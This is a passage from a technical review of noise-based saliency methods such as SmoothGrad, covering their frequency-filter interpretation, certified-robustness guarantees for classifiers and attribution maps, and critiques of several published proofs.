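The squared slope in x₁ is 100 cos²(10x₁), which averages to 50 over many waves because a squared cosine averages one half. Squaring before averaging stops the positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so x₁ ranks first again. VarGrad also ranks x₁ first, but it gives x₂ exactly zero, and would do so even if the coefficient of x₂ were 1,000 instead of 0.1. VarGrad measures only changes in slope, so it is zero everywhere for a purely linear network. Sarpong and Commey remark that SmoothGrad and VarGrad both estimate the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, but only SmoothGrad does.

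Squaring also introduces errors. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) justifies squared gradients by showing that a small random disturbance of one feature makes the output vary in proportion to that feature's squared gradient. This proportionality fails for larger disturbances. In the worked example, σ² times the mean squared gradient is 0.0025 for x₂, which equals the variance x₂ causes, but 12.5 for x₁, which is 25 times the variance of 0.5 that x₁ causes. This exaggeration can also produce a wrong ranking. For f = x₂ + 0.01 sin(500x₁), SmoothGrad-Squared gives x₁ a score of 12.5 and x₂ a score of 1, although x₁ can never move the output by more than 0.02. Plain SmoothGrad ranks these inputs correctly. Neither variant is safe without some knowledge of how large the rapid variation is. Experiments that remove pixels have tended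 to favour squared gradients, which suggests that cancellation is often the greater problem in practice.

Cancellation also affects slow variation. Suppose a pixel already has the value that maximizes the class score, as in f = −x² at x = 0. The raw gradient is zero, and so is the SmoothGrad average, because the slopes on the two sides cancel. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) make the general point in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that symmetric noise leaves only the part of the response that differs between the two directions. The mean squared slope in this example is 4σ², which does show that the pixel matters.

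### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient

In a 2018 workshop paper, *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all of this. They expanded the gradient around the input as a Taylor series and averaged each term over the noise. The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric, leaving the raw gradient plus higher derivatives multiplied by even powers of σ. Since none of these terms looks like a smoothing operation, they concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 technical review, still repeats the conclusion.

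The series is correct for sufficiently smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow. The average E[∇f(x + z)] weights the gradient at each nearby point by a Gaussian. Mathematicians call this operation convolution, and it is what smoothing with a Gaussian kernel means. The Taylor series is the same quantity written in another form. For the slope 10 cos(10x₁) at x₁ = 0, the series is

10 (1 − 50σ² + (50σ²)²/2 − (50σ²)³/6 + …),

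which sums to 10 exp(−50σ²), exactly the factor by which convolution shrinks the wave. With σ = 0.5 the first two terms alone give −115, so nobody could recognise the smoothing from the early part of the series. The smoothing appears in the sum, not in any one term.

The argument is also limited for ReLU networks, because every higher derivative is zero inside a linear region. At input A of the toy network, the series therefore reduces to the raw gradient, (1, 0), but the actual average is (0.53, 0.47) because some noisy copies cross into the other region. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are only piecewise smooth and respond that a network can approximate any smooth function. However, a smooth function close to a ReLU network must still have very large higher derivatives near the kinks.

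Their second claim, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, is partly right. Adding a constant to every gradient leaves the variance unchanged, so VarGrad does not depend on the value of the gradient at the input itself, as the zero for x₂ in the table illustrates. But VarGrad is computed entirely from gradients at nearby inputs, so the gradient throughout the neighbourhood determines it.

### Noise and gradient as a filter

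Convolution also explains why a map depends so strongly on σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the network as a sum of waves of different frequencies and follow what happens to each one. Differentiating sin(kx) multiplies its height by k, so a raw gradient exaggerates rapid variation. Engineers call this a high-pass filter. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by exp(−(kσ)²/2), which suppresses rapid variation and is a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad does both, so the weight of each wave in the map is

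k exp(−(kσ)²/2).

This is small for slow waves, small again for very fast ones, and largest at k = 1/σ. The combination is a band-pass filter, and σ sets the position of the band. For three waves of equal height, the weights are:

| σ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 60.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 6.07 | below 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |

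The k = 100 wave dominates the attribution map at σ = 0.01, the k = 10 wave at σ = 0.1, and the slowest wave at σ = 0.5. Each map is a valid measurement of a different frequency band, so two researchers who choose different σ can rank the same pixels in opposite orders and both be correct.

Frequency here means how quickly the output changes with a pixel's brightness, not fine detail across the picture. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.1 favours waves about 0.63 long, more than half the range from black to white. Smoothing weakens a wave more when the wave depends on many pixels at once. For the sine of a sum of 10,000 pixels, independent noise of 0.1 on each pixel adds up to noise of 10 on the sum. The wave then disappears from the smoothed model, even though it varies slowly with any single pixel.

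Earlier experiments had already found the sensitivity that this account predicts. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared SmoothGrad maps of 1,735 ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.2 with maps of the same images at 0.1 and 0.3. The maps changed a great deal for ordinary classifiers, but much less for classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. For one design, GoogLeNet, this training made the average rank correlation between maps 2.5 times as high. This may be because the responses of classifiers trained this way contain little rapid variation, so changing σ has little effect on what the filter removes.

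Most users set σ by eye or follow the old advice of 10 to 20 per cent, and two proposals aim to replace this habit. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and Ma (2024) also start from convolution, and their method, AdaptGrad, chooses σ adaptively. They report that it removes almost all the noise from raw gradients. By this section's argument, that result alone doesn't show that the map is more faithful, because a filter can also remove signal.

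Mehrpanah and colleagues instead look for the σ whose band best matches the network's spectrum. They compute SmoothGrad-Squared at a range of noise levels, multiply each result by σ to the power 5/2 to correct for the changing size of the filter, and choose the level with the highest value. They do this for a whole dataset, one image or one pixel. They also propose SpectralLens, which averages the squared maps over many values of σ so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single band.

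The theory behind this choice of σ has a gap. The band-pass formula is exact for the signed average, but Mehrpanah and colleagues apply a similar formula to squared gradients, and their derivation replaces an average of squares with the square of a weighted average. In the worked example, their formula gives x₁ a score of almost zero at σ = 0.5, whereas the true mean square is 50. Squared gradients keep their fast waves as σ grows, so in this example the mean square stays near 50 and the proposed score keeps rising without peaking. Mehrpanah and colleagues did find peaks for a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, but they blended each image with noise instead of adding noise to it, so little of the image was left at high noise levels. The rule may still be useful as a convention, since everyone who applies it will get the same σ. But it has not been proven to select the most informative σ,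 and on ImageNet its deletion score was worse than that of the customary 10 per cent.

### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

If more noise gives steadier maps of a more distant function, there should be a measurable exchange between the two. Ye and Farnia set out to prove and measure it. Their stability error concerns the training data. It asks how much the replacement of a single training example can alter the distance between a network's map and the average map over all possible training sets. They assume T steps of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, with steps that shrink at least as fast as c/t, and a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most β. Under these assumptions, the upper bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for the raw gradient multiplied by

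(K/σ)^(1/(βc + 1)),

where K depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent makes it weaker. If βc = 1, for instance, σ must be four times as large to halve the bound.

On the other side stands the fidelity error, the distance from the raw map, which Ye and Farnia bound by

Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input features and Λ is another constant computed from the weights. The bound is proportional to σ, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels √m is about 388. A bound of this form requires a gradient that changes gradually, so it cannot hold for ReLU networks. In the toy network, an input just beside the switch has a raw map of (1, 0) and a smoothed map of about (0.5, 0.5). The distance is 0.71 however small σ is, while the bound shrinks to zero.

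The experiments nevertheless used ReLU networks, a ResNet34 on the small images of CIFAR10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. As expected, when σ rose, the distance between the maps of two networks trained on separate data fell, and the distance between the smoothed and raw maps grew. The fall in the first distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging shortens gradients by cancelling slopes of opposite sign, and short vectors lie close together whatever their directions. Multiplying every map by 0.1 would also cut the distance by a factor of ten.

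Two other measures avoid most of this problem. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. The second is the overlap between their 500 highest-scoring pixels. Ye and Farnia calculated both on 512 ImageNet images, with 15 per cent noise and 100 copies. The table includes every row in which SSIM did not rise. Grad-CAM, one of the methods in the table, builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of that method.

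| Networks compared | Method | SSIM, unsmoothed → smoothed | Top-500 overlap, unsmoothed → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate training data | Raw gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Same | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Same | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Same | Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 → 0.886 | 0.127 → 0.221 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | Raw gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
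| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Same | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Overlap rose in all 16 comparisons, while SSIM rose in 13. Grad-CAM maps already looked very similar before smoothing, and smoothing sometimes visibly changed only one map of a pair. For raw gradients and Integrated Gradients, stability on both measures was greatest at an intermediate σ. Even after smoothing, two ResNet50s trained on separate data shared only about 109 of their top 500 pixels.

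The fidelity error counts against smoothing only if the raw map is right. In an appendix, Ye and Farnia train ten networks on ten parts of ImageNet and describe the result as trading variance for bias, with the raw map as the ground truth. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants the derivative at the exact input. But at x₁ = 0.157 in the worked example, the sine is at its peak, so the raw gradient for x₁ is zero even though x₁ is still the input that matters. The smoothed map is almost identical there, so neither map shows that x₁ matters.

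### How far the smoothed model is from the network

The distance between the two functions varies a great deal from one network to another. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call it the explanation gap, and define it as the squared distance between the gradient of the network and the gradient of the surrogate that an explanation method puts in its place, added up over the data. They estimate it indirectly. For each map they calculate the expected frequency, a number that is higher for grainy pictures than for smooth ones, and they take the difference between the raw map and the treated map as a proxy for the gap. The results for SmoothGrad, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000, were:

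| Network | Raw map | SmoothGrad map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLUs | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with smooth units | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

By this measure, SmoothGrad changed the plain ReLU network's maps about twenty times as much as those of the same design with smooth units, because the smooth network's response had less for the noise to remove. The researchers take this as a reason to change the network instead of the explanation. If the raw gradient is already smooth, it can serve as the explanation without a surrogate that differs from the network.

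However, the proxy can miss large differences. Expected frequency measures graininess and ignores position, so a map shifted from the gazelle to the grass beside it would still show a gap of zero. The tiny figure for the vision transformer therefore doesn't prove that its smoothed and raw maps highlight the same pixels. SmoothGrad doesn't need a proxy. The surrogate is the smoothed model and its gradient is the SmoothGrad map, so the gap is the difference between that map and the raw one, as in Ye and Farnia's fidelity experiments.

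An older experiment suggests that smoothed gradients can preserve a lot of information about the original network. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) describes attempts to copy a hidden classifier using the gradients it returned for chosen inputs. The copies performed just as well when SmoothGrad averages replaced the raw gradients, even with σ as large as the standard deviation of the CIFAR10 data. The researchers expected performance to fall at some higher σ but did not reach that point. The result counts against any claim that the smoothed model is usually unrelated to the network, but it doesn't settle whether individual maps are faithful, because a copy can classify well and still respond to different pixels than the original does.

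A comparison by Myana and colleagues is less favourable to SmoothGrad. They revealed the pixels of an image in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. SmoothGrad had the lowest score on all six networks. On ResNet101 it scored 0.18, and the next lowest method scored 0.31. But the other five methods all accumulate scores along a path from a reference image to the input, which is close to what the test does. The comparison also omits the raw gradient, so it shows that SmoothGrad ranked pixels poorly for this purpose but not that smoothing was the cause.

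### Agreement between networks

Ye and Farnia consider it a success when smoothing makes the maps of two networks more alike. Five years earlier, Bansal and colleagues had reported the same kind of change as a warning. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial changes, using only photographs that both classified correctly. The robust version got 56 per cent of ImageNet validation images right, against 76 per cent for the ordinary one, so the two were clearly different classifiers. As the number of noisy copies rose from zero to 800, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map grew more similar to the robust network's raw gradient, with SSIM up to about 1.4 times as high on average. A user who saw the smoothed map could mistake the ordinary network for a robust one.

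Which reading is right depends on what the user wants to learn. Someone debugging a misclassification wants to understand one network, and if two networks fail for different reasons, their maps should differ. Ye and Farnia accept this and recommend high fidelity for such work. They argue that scientific discovery is different. For example, researchers have used saliency maps to look for the region of a retinal photograph related to anaemia. They were using the network to study the condition. If a highlighted region disappears when someone trains the same design on another sample of patients, it was probably never evidence about anaemia. For this purpose, a map that is less faithful to one network but recurs across networks may be better.

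The reply is sound, since nobody should build a medical hypothesis on a pattern that appears in only one training run, but a pattern that recurs after smoothing may still be incomplete. Suppose the true relationship in the data is 0.1x₂ + sin(10x₁), and every network learns it well. At x₁ = 0, the raw maps all rank x₁ first. The smoothed maps with σ = 0.5 agree just as well, but they all leave out x₁, the main cause. If instead the sine term is an accident of training, with its peaks in a different place in each network, the raw scores for x₁ vary from network to network, and smoothing correctly removes them.

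Averaging over noisy inputs gives the same map in both cases. Averaging the raw maps of many separately trained networks would distinguish them, because a wave that all the networks share would remain while accidental ones cancelled out. It would also keep any misleading shortcut that the networks all learned from the same data, such as a mark left by one hospital's camera. Ye and Farnia mention an earlier proposal to average over networks, but object that training them all takes a lot of computation.

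## The view that the noise should be part of the model

SmoothGrad describes the smoothed model exactly but the original network only roughly. One response is to use the smoothed model in place of the original network, so that the smoothed map explains the model in use. Averaging also limits how quickly a model's output can change, so researchers can prove that its answers, and some explanations of them, stay the same under small changes to the input.

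The toy network that returns the larger of its two inputs shows the gain in accuracy. At input A with σ = 0.1, the smoothed map predicts that moving x₂ up or down by 0.1 will move the output by 0.047 in the same direction. Both predictions are off by between 0.04 and 0.05 for the original network, but by less than 0.015 for the smoothed model, whose output rises by 0.061 and falls by 0.034.

### Randomized smoothing

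The usual way to build noise into a classifier is randomized smoothing. Others had proposed the technique with weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible for Gaussian noise. The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, the user makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

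g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + z) = c), where z is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f returns "gazelle" for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up class for a share p_B. Then g returns "gazelle" for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

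In their proof, Cohen and colleagues find the worst base classifier that fits the known shares. With two classes, this classifier splits the input space along a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the image moves. If the image moves a distance ρ, the classifier's share for "gazelle" falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − ρ/σ). The share is 0.81 after a move of 0.1 and reaches one half at 0.32, where "gazelle" loses its majority. Every other classifier with the same initial share keeps at least as large a share after the same move. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to a network of any size. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the two shares alone.

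A radius of 0.32 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each in steps of 1/255. A change of length 0.32 could move one value by about 82 steps, or about 6,700 values by one step each. The noise that provides this protection has a typical length of 97, about 300 times the radius.

Nobody can compute the exact shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to set a lower limit on its share. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "gazelle", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is still 0.32. Even if all 100,000 are assigned to the same class, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 here.

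An ordinary network would classify such noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same amount of noise. Adopting this approach therefore usually means replacing the original network with a retrained one and averaging its answers. On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 classified 67 per cent of images correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The smoothed network was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49 per cent of images. With σ = 1, its accuracy fell to 44 per cent, and it was both correct and certified to a radius of 3 on only 12 per cent.

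### From stable answers to stable maps

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) extended the guarantee from class labels to saliency maps. The same reasoning works for any quantity between 0 and 1. If h̃ is its average over Gaussian noise, moving the input by a distance ρ changes Φ⁻¹(h̃) by at most ρ/σ.

They first tried a version of SmoothGrad that averages absolute gradients, scaled so that the largest entry in each noisy map is 1. With the usual 50 copies, sampling uncertainty was so large that the method could certify the order of two pixels only if their scores differed by at least 0.79. Using 8,192 copies reduced this margin to about 0.06, but the certificates still guaranteed almost nothing. Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, converts the entries of each noisy map to ones and zeros before averaging. If the largest tenth of the entries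 become ones, a pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it reached the top tenth.

Suppose σ = 0.15 and an attacker can move the image by 0.03. A pixel with a score of 0.90 can fall no lower than 0.86, and a pixel with a score of 0.81 can rise no higher than 0.86, so the attacker cannot reverse their order. Levine and colleagues combined such comparisons to calculate a lower bound on how many top-ranked pixels stay in the top group. They tested this for the top 20 per cent of pixels in ImageNet images, with ρ = 0.03. At that limit, an attacker could change only 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness step each.

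Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels instead of the overlap between whole maps. They treat attribution as segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a label. For each noisy copy, they label the top K per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". If a pixel gets the same label in more than a share τ of all noisy copies, that label cannot change within a radius

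R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With their settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, this is 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10. They use 100 noisy copies to test whether each pixel passes the threshold, and mark a pixel as undecided if the evidence is too weak. The resulting three-colour map shows what the attribution highlights and where it is stable.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. They could certify almost no pixels for raw gradients computed at the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RISE combined stability with accurate highlighting much better. LRP passes the output score back through the network by fixed sharing rules. RISE hides random parts of the image and combines the masks according to the resulting scores. It already averages over many random masks, which may help explain its stability.

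A third approach has a flaw in its proof. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, draw the noise evenly from a ball of radius r around the image. If two images are close, their balls overlap, and their averaged maps can differ only because of the parts outside the overlap. Let V_S be the volume of one ball, V_U the total volume outside the overlap, and M the greatest possible length of an unsmoothed map. The two averaged maps then differ by at most a = M V_U/V_S. From this, Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine similarity between the maps, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is at least

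‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²),

where h is the averaged map at the original image. The limit on the difference is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The function f(x) = |x| has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. With r = 1, the balls around −1 and 1 touch only at zero. The averaged slopes are −1 and 1, so their cosine similarity is −1, while the formula promises at least 0.45. A correct lower bound is √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) when a is smaller than ‖h‖, and there is no useful guarantee otherwise.

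The correction removes the published guarantees for ImageNet, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 with r no larger than 3.5. In 150,528 dimensions, balls of that size have practically no overlap even when their centres are only 0.5 apart, so a is twice M and always exceeds ‖h‖. At that distance, r would have to be above 140 before the corrected bound could guarantee anything. Wang and Kong's attacks on handwritten digits never broke their stated bound, but this does not prove that the bound holds.

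The direct tests of smoothing don't depend on the theorem. These tests used an attack designed to distort the map and measured the overlap between the map's top pixels before and after the attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, smoothing raised this overlap from 0.34 to 0.39 for raw gradients and from 0.47 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. Smoothing slightly reduced the overlap for two of the three networks that already had some form of robust training.

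All three methods smooth the map but not the classifier, so they provide stability without the match between map and model that motivated this view. Inside the certified radius, the map may stay the same while the classifier's answer changes. Thresholding adds another mismatch, because averaging ones and zeros based on absolute gradients does not give the gradient of the smoothed model.

How well SmoothGrad matches a smoothed classifier depends on what the classifier averages. Randomized smoothing counts the base network's answers, while SmoothGrad usually averages the gradients of class scores. A pixel that only makes a confident answer more confident affects the average score but not the count. SmoothGrad can match the deployed model better if that model returns the average of the base network's class probabilities. Applying SmoothGrad to those probabilities then gives the exact gradient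 of the deployed model, and the guarantee for quantities between 0 and 1 covers the model's output.

### Dropping features instead of adding noise

Some explanations select features instead of scoring them. The selection is a mask α, with 1 for each feature kept and 0 for each feature hidden. The user checks it by running the network on the masked image. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) give an example in which a network recognised a goldfish from the selected quarter of a photograph. Adding a single patch from the same photograph changed the answer to "axolotl". They call a selection stable if adding more of the image never changes the answer.

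Gaussian certificates cannot cover changes of this size. In an image divided into 64 patches, each patch has 2,352 colour values. Hiding a mid-grey patch by setting it to black moves the image by about 24, but the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify with σ = 0.25 is 0.95.

Adding noise to the mask instead of the pixels causes a different problem. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and a classifier returns 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the feature by a mask value of 0 should hide it, so the classifier should return 0. Gaussian noise turns that mask value into a small positive or negative number, so the input is positive half the time and the average output is 0.5. If the feature had been 0 from the start, the input would stay 0 despite the noise, and the classifier would return 0. The noisy mask therefore leaks information about the feature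 it is meant to hide.

Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS) avoids the leak by multiplying the mask by random ones and zeros, so a feature hidden by the original mask stays hidden. It keeps each selected feature with probability λ and averages the base classifier's class probabilities over these random masks.

The proof of stability is short. Adding one feature to the selection affects the base classifier only when the random mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ. Each time, a class probability can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most λ. If the winning class has average probability g_A and the runner-up has g_B, adding r features can lower the first by at most λr and raise the second by the same amount. The answer therefore cannot change while r is below

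(g_A − g_B) / (2λ).

With λ = 1/4, g_A = 0.90 and g_B = 0.05, this is 1.7, so the user can safely add any one feature. Because the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, the limit is at most 1/(2λ), which is 2 for this λ. Certifying more features requires a smaller λ, which leaves the base classifier with less of the image. The same formula, applied to the average probabilities for the whole image, limits how many unselected features the user can safely remove from it.

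Xue and colleagues also found a way to avoid sampling error. If each of 64 patches were kept or dropped independently, an exact average would need 2⁶⁴ masks. Their proof requires only that each patch has probability λ of being kept, so the choices can depend on one another. They give each patch a fixed offset and use one shared random number to decide which patches to keep. This produces only 64 distinct masks, so they can run the model on all of them and get an exact average that is the same every time.

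In the tests, accuracy fell as λ fell, especially for ResNet50. The Vision Transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost less accuracy when features were missing. The researchers also searched for features that would change the answer when added to a selection. They often found none, even when the additions covered up to half the image, far beyond the certified limits. A certificate doesn't guarantee that a selection is useful, since a selection that includes every feature is perfectly stable.

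### Guarantees without a smoothed model

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure how often adding features changes the network's answer, rather than checking whether any addition can change it. Their stability rate τ_r is the probability that the answer stays the same after a random addition of up to r features. The user estimates it by running the network on randomly drawn additions and counting how often the answer stays the same. They call this soft stability, and it applies directly to the original network.

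A standard result in statistics gives the number of draws needed to be within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, 150 draws are enough, regardless of the size of the network or the number of features.

Jin and colleagues also describe a test for what they call hard stability, in which no addition within the limit changes the answer. If 59 random additions all leave the answer unchanged, the user can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of additions change it. This is weaker than the name suggests. Suppose an explanation leaves 147 patches unselected and only one of them would change the answer if added. The 59 random additions would miss that patch about two times in three, and the explanation would pass. Only the MuS certificate guarantees that no addition within its limit changes the answer.

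The guarantees differ in what they protect and how much work they need:

| Source | What stays the same | Size of change | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The answer of the smoothed classifier | Distance 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet images | 100,000 noisy copies, 110 seconds per image |
| Levine and colleagues | A minimum number of top-ranked pixels | Distance 0.03 | 8,192 noisy copies |
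| Anani and colleagues | The label of each certified pixel | Distance 0.10 | 100 noisy copies |
| Xue and colleagues | The answer of the smoothed classifier | At most 1/(2λ) features | 64 fixed masks |
| Jin and colleagues | The original network's answer, for a measured share of additions | Any number of features | 150 draws for an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence |

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, still generally improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. According to their theory, smoothing most weakens the parts of the network's response that depend on many patches at once. If part of the response depends on k particular patches all being visible, random masking leaves them all visible with probability λᵏ. With λ = 0.5, an effect that depends on one patch keeps half its strength, while one that depends on five keeps about 3 per cent.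 A smoothed model can therefore be more stable because it has lost most of the original network's response to combinations of patches.

The theorem on the benefit of smoothing is less convincing than the experiments, because it holds the margin (the distance from the point where the answer changes) constant, and smoothing can shrink the margin too. If the difference between two class scores is a sum of contributions from visible patches, masking multiplies both the margin and the effect of each patch by λ, so stability doesn't improve.

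### Smoothness from training

Training can also make a network's own gradient smoother, so it can be used without averaging. The best-known method is adversarial training, which searches for small changes to each training image that make the network fail and trains the network to resist them. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* gives a geometric reason why this should improve raw gradients. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, so it points along the shortest route to a different answer. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, and the gradient at an input may point towards where one of those pieces would lie if it were extended, instead of towards the actual boundary.

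The researchers proved that a smoother gradient reduces this problem. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance (a different λ from the one in MuS), then the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. They tested this with attacks that searched for the nearest boundary. On ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.41 for one trained to resist input changes of length up to 3. Part of that drop may reflect shorter gradients, since resisting small changes tends to reduce the slope.

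Measurements of where the attribution falls avoid this problem. In 1,500 images with a box marked around the object, the share of the raw gradient's attribution inside the box was 47 per cent for the ordinary network and 60 per cent for the robust one. SmoothGrad on the ordinary network reached 55 per cent. Another measure, based on the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores, stayed at 0.33. The boxes are also an imperfect standard, because some miss relevant objects or include too much background, and a network may use the background.

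Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the activations in an early layer by mixing each one with its neighbours, using fixed Gaussian weights. The filter adds no random noise, so the same input always gives the same result and there is nothing to average. The saliency map is the ordinary gradient of the network in use.

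They compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with the filter on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when they added noise to the input, and the filter improved this further. But adversarial training worsened another measure of stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output scores. The filter recovered some of the loss, but the ordinary networks still had the best values in the main comparison for every dataset and both attribution methods.

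The effects on faithfulness were mixed. Bhusal and colleagues measured it by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how much the network's accuracy fell. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the filter to adversarial training raised the score for raw gradients from 0.13 to 0.19 but lowered the score for Integrated Gradients from 0.40 to 0.38. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNette images was 96.3 per cent for the ordinary network, 70.8 per cent after adversarial training, and 66.6 per cent after adversarial training with the filter.

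Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw-gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 on whether the explanation gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
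|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training with filter | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the smoother maps, but the study didn't test whether the maps helped them predict what a network would do. The trust ratings give some reason for concern, because students put more trust in the maps from the adversarially trained networks, which misclassified unaltered images about twice as often as the ordinary ones on the study's two datasets. Those networks were much better at resisting deliberate attacks, but the students couldn't tell from the maps alone which kind of reliability they were judging.

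### A stable map can still be wrong

The main objection to certificates is that they prove a map will stay the same without proving that it is right. The proofs for Sparsified SmoothGrad and pixel-level certificates work for any rule that assigns ones and zeros to pixels, so they would certify the constant disc as readily as a good explanation. Anani and colleagues found a real example when they computed raw gradients and Guided BackProp at the final layer of a ResNet-18. Both methods produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. These maps had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but they located the right picture no better than chance in a test with four pictures in a grid.

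The same maps did well on another common test. Deleting the pixels they marked as important sharply reduced the network's confidence, even though those pixels were not concentrated on the right object. Anani and colleagues suspect that removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network whatever the picture contains.

There is a good reply to the objection when the explanation is the gradient of the model in use. If that gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, calculus guarantees that its prediction for a change δ is wrong by at most

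L‖δ‖² / 2.

The corrected bound on smoothed gradients limits L to no more than G/σ, where G is the greatest length of the base network's gradient. With G = 1 and σ = 0.25, the prediction for any change of length 0.1 is within 0.02 of the true value. Stability does imply faithfulness in this case, because the map is already tied to the model's output. The disc and the thresholded maps are not tied to it in this way. The guarantee is also useful only for small changes. Hiding a patch makes a change of length 24, for which the permitted error is over 1,000, while the output lies between 0 and 1.

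The reply also depends on people using the smoothed model, which is slower and often less accurate. Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, and gave no answer 12 per cent of the time because no class was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 per cent, but the classifier needed 100 times as many runs of the base network. These drawbacks are easier to accept for someone who already wants protection against small changes to the input. But someone investigating why an existing network made a particular mistake may find that the smoothed model doesn't make it.

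## The view that noise belongs in the test of an explanation

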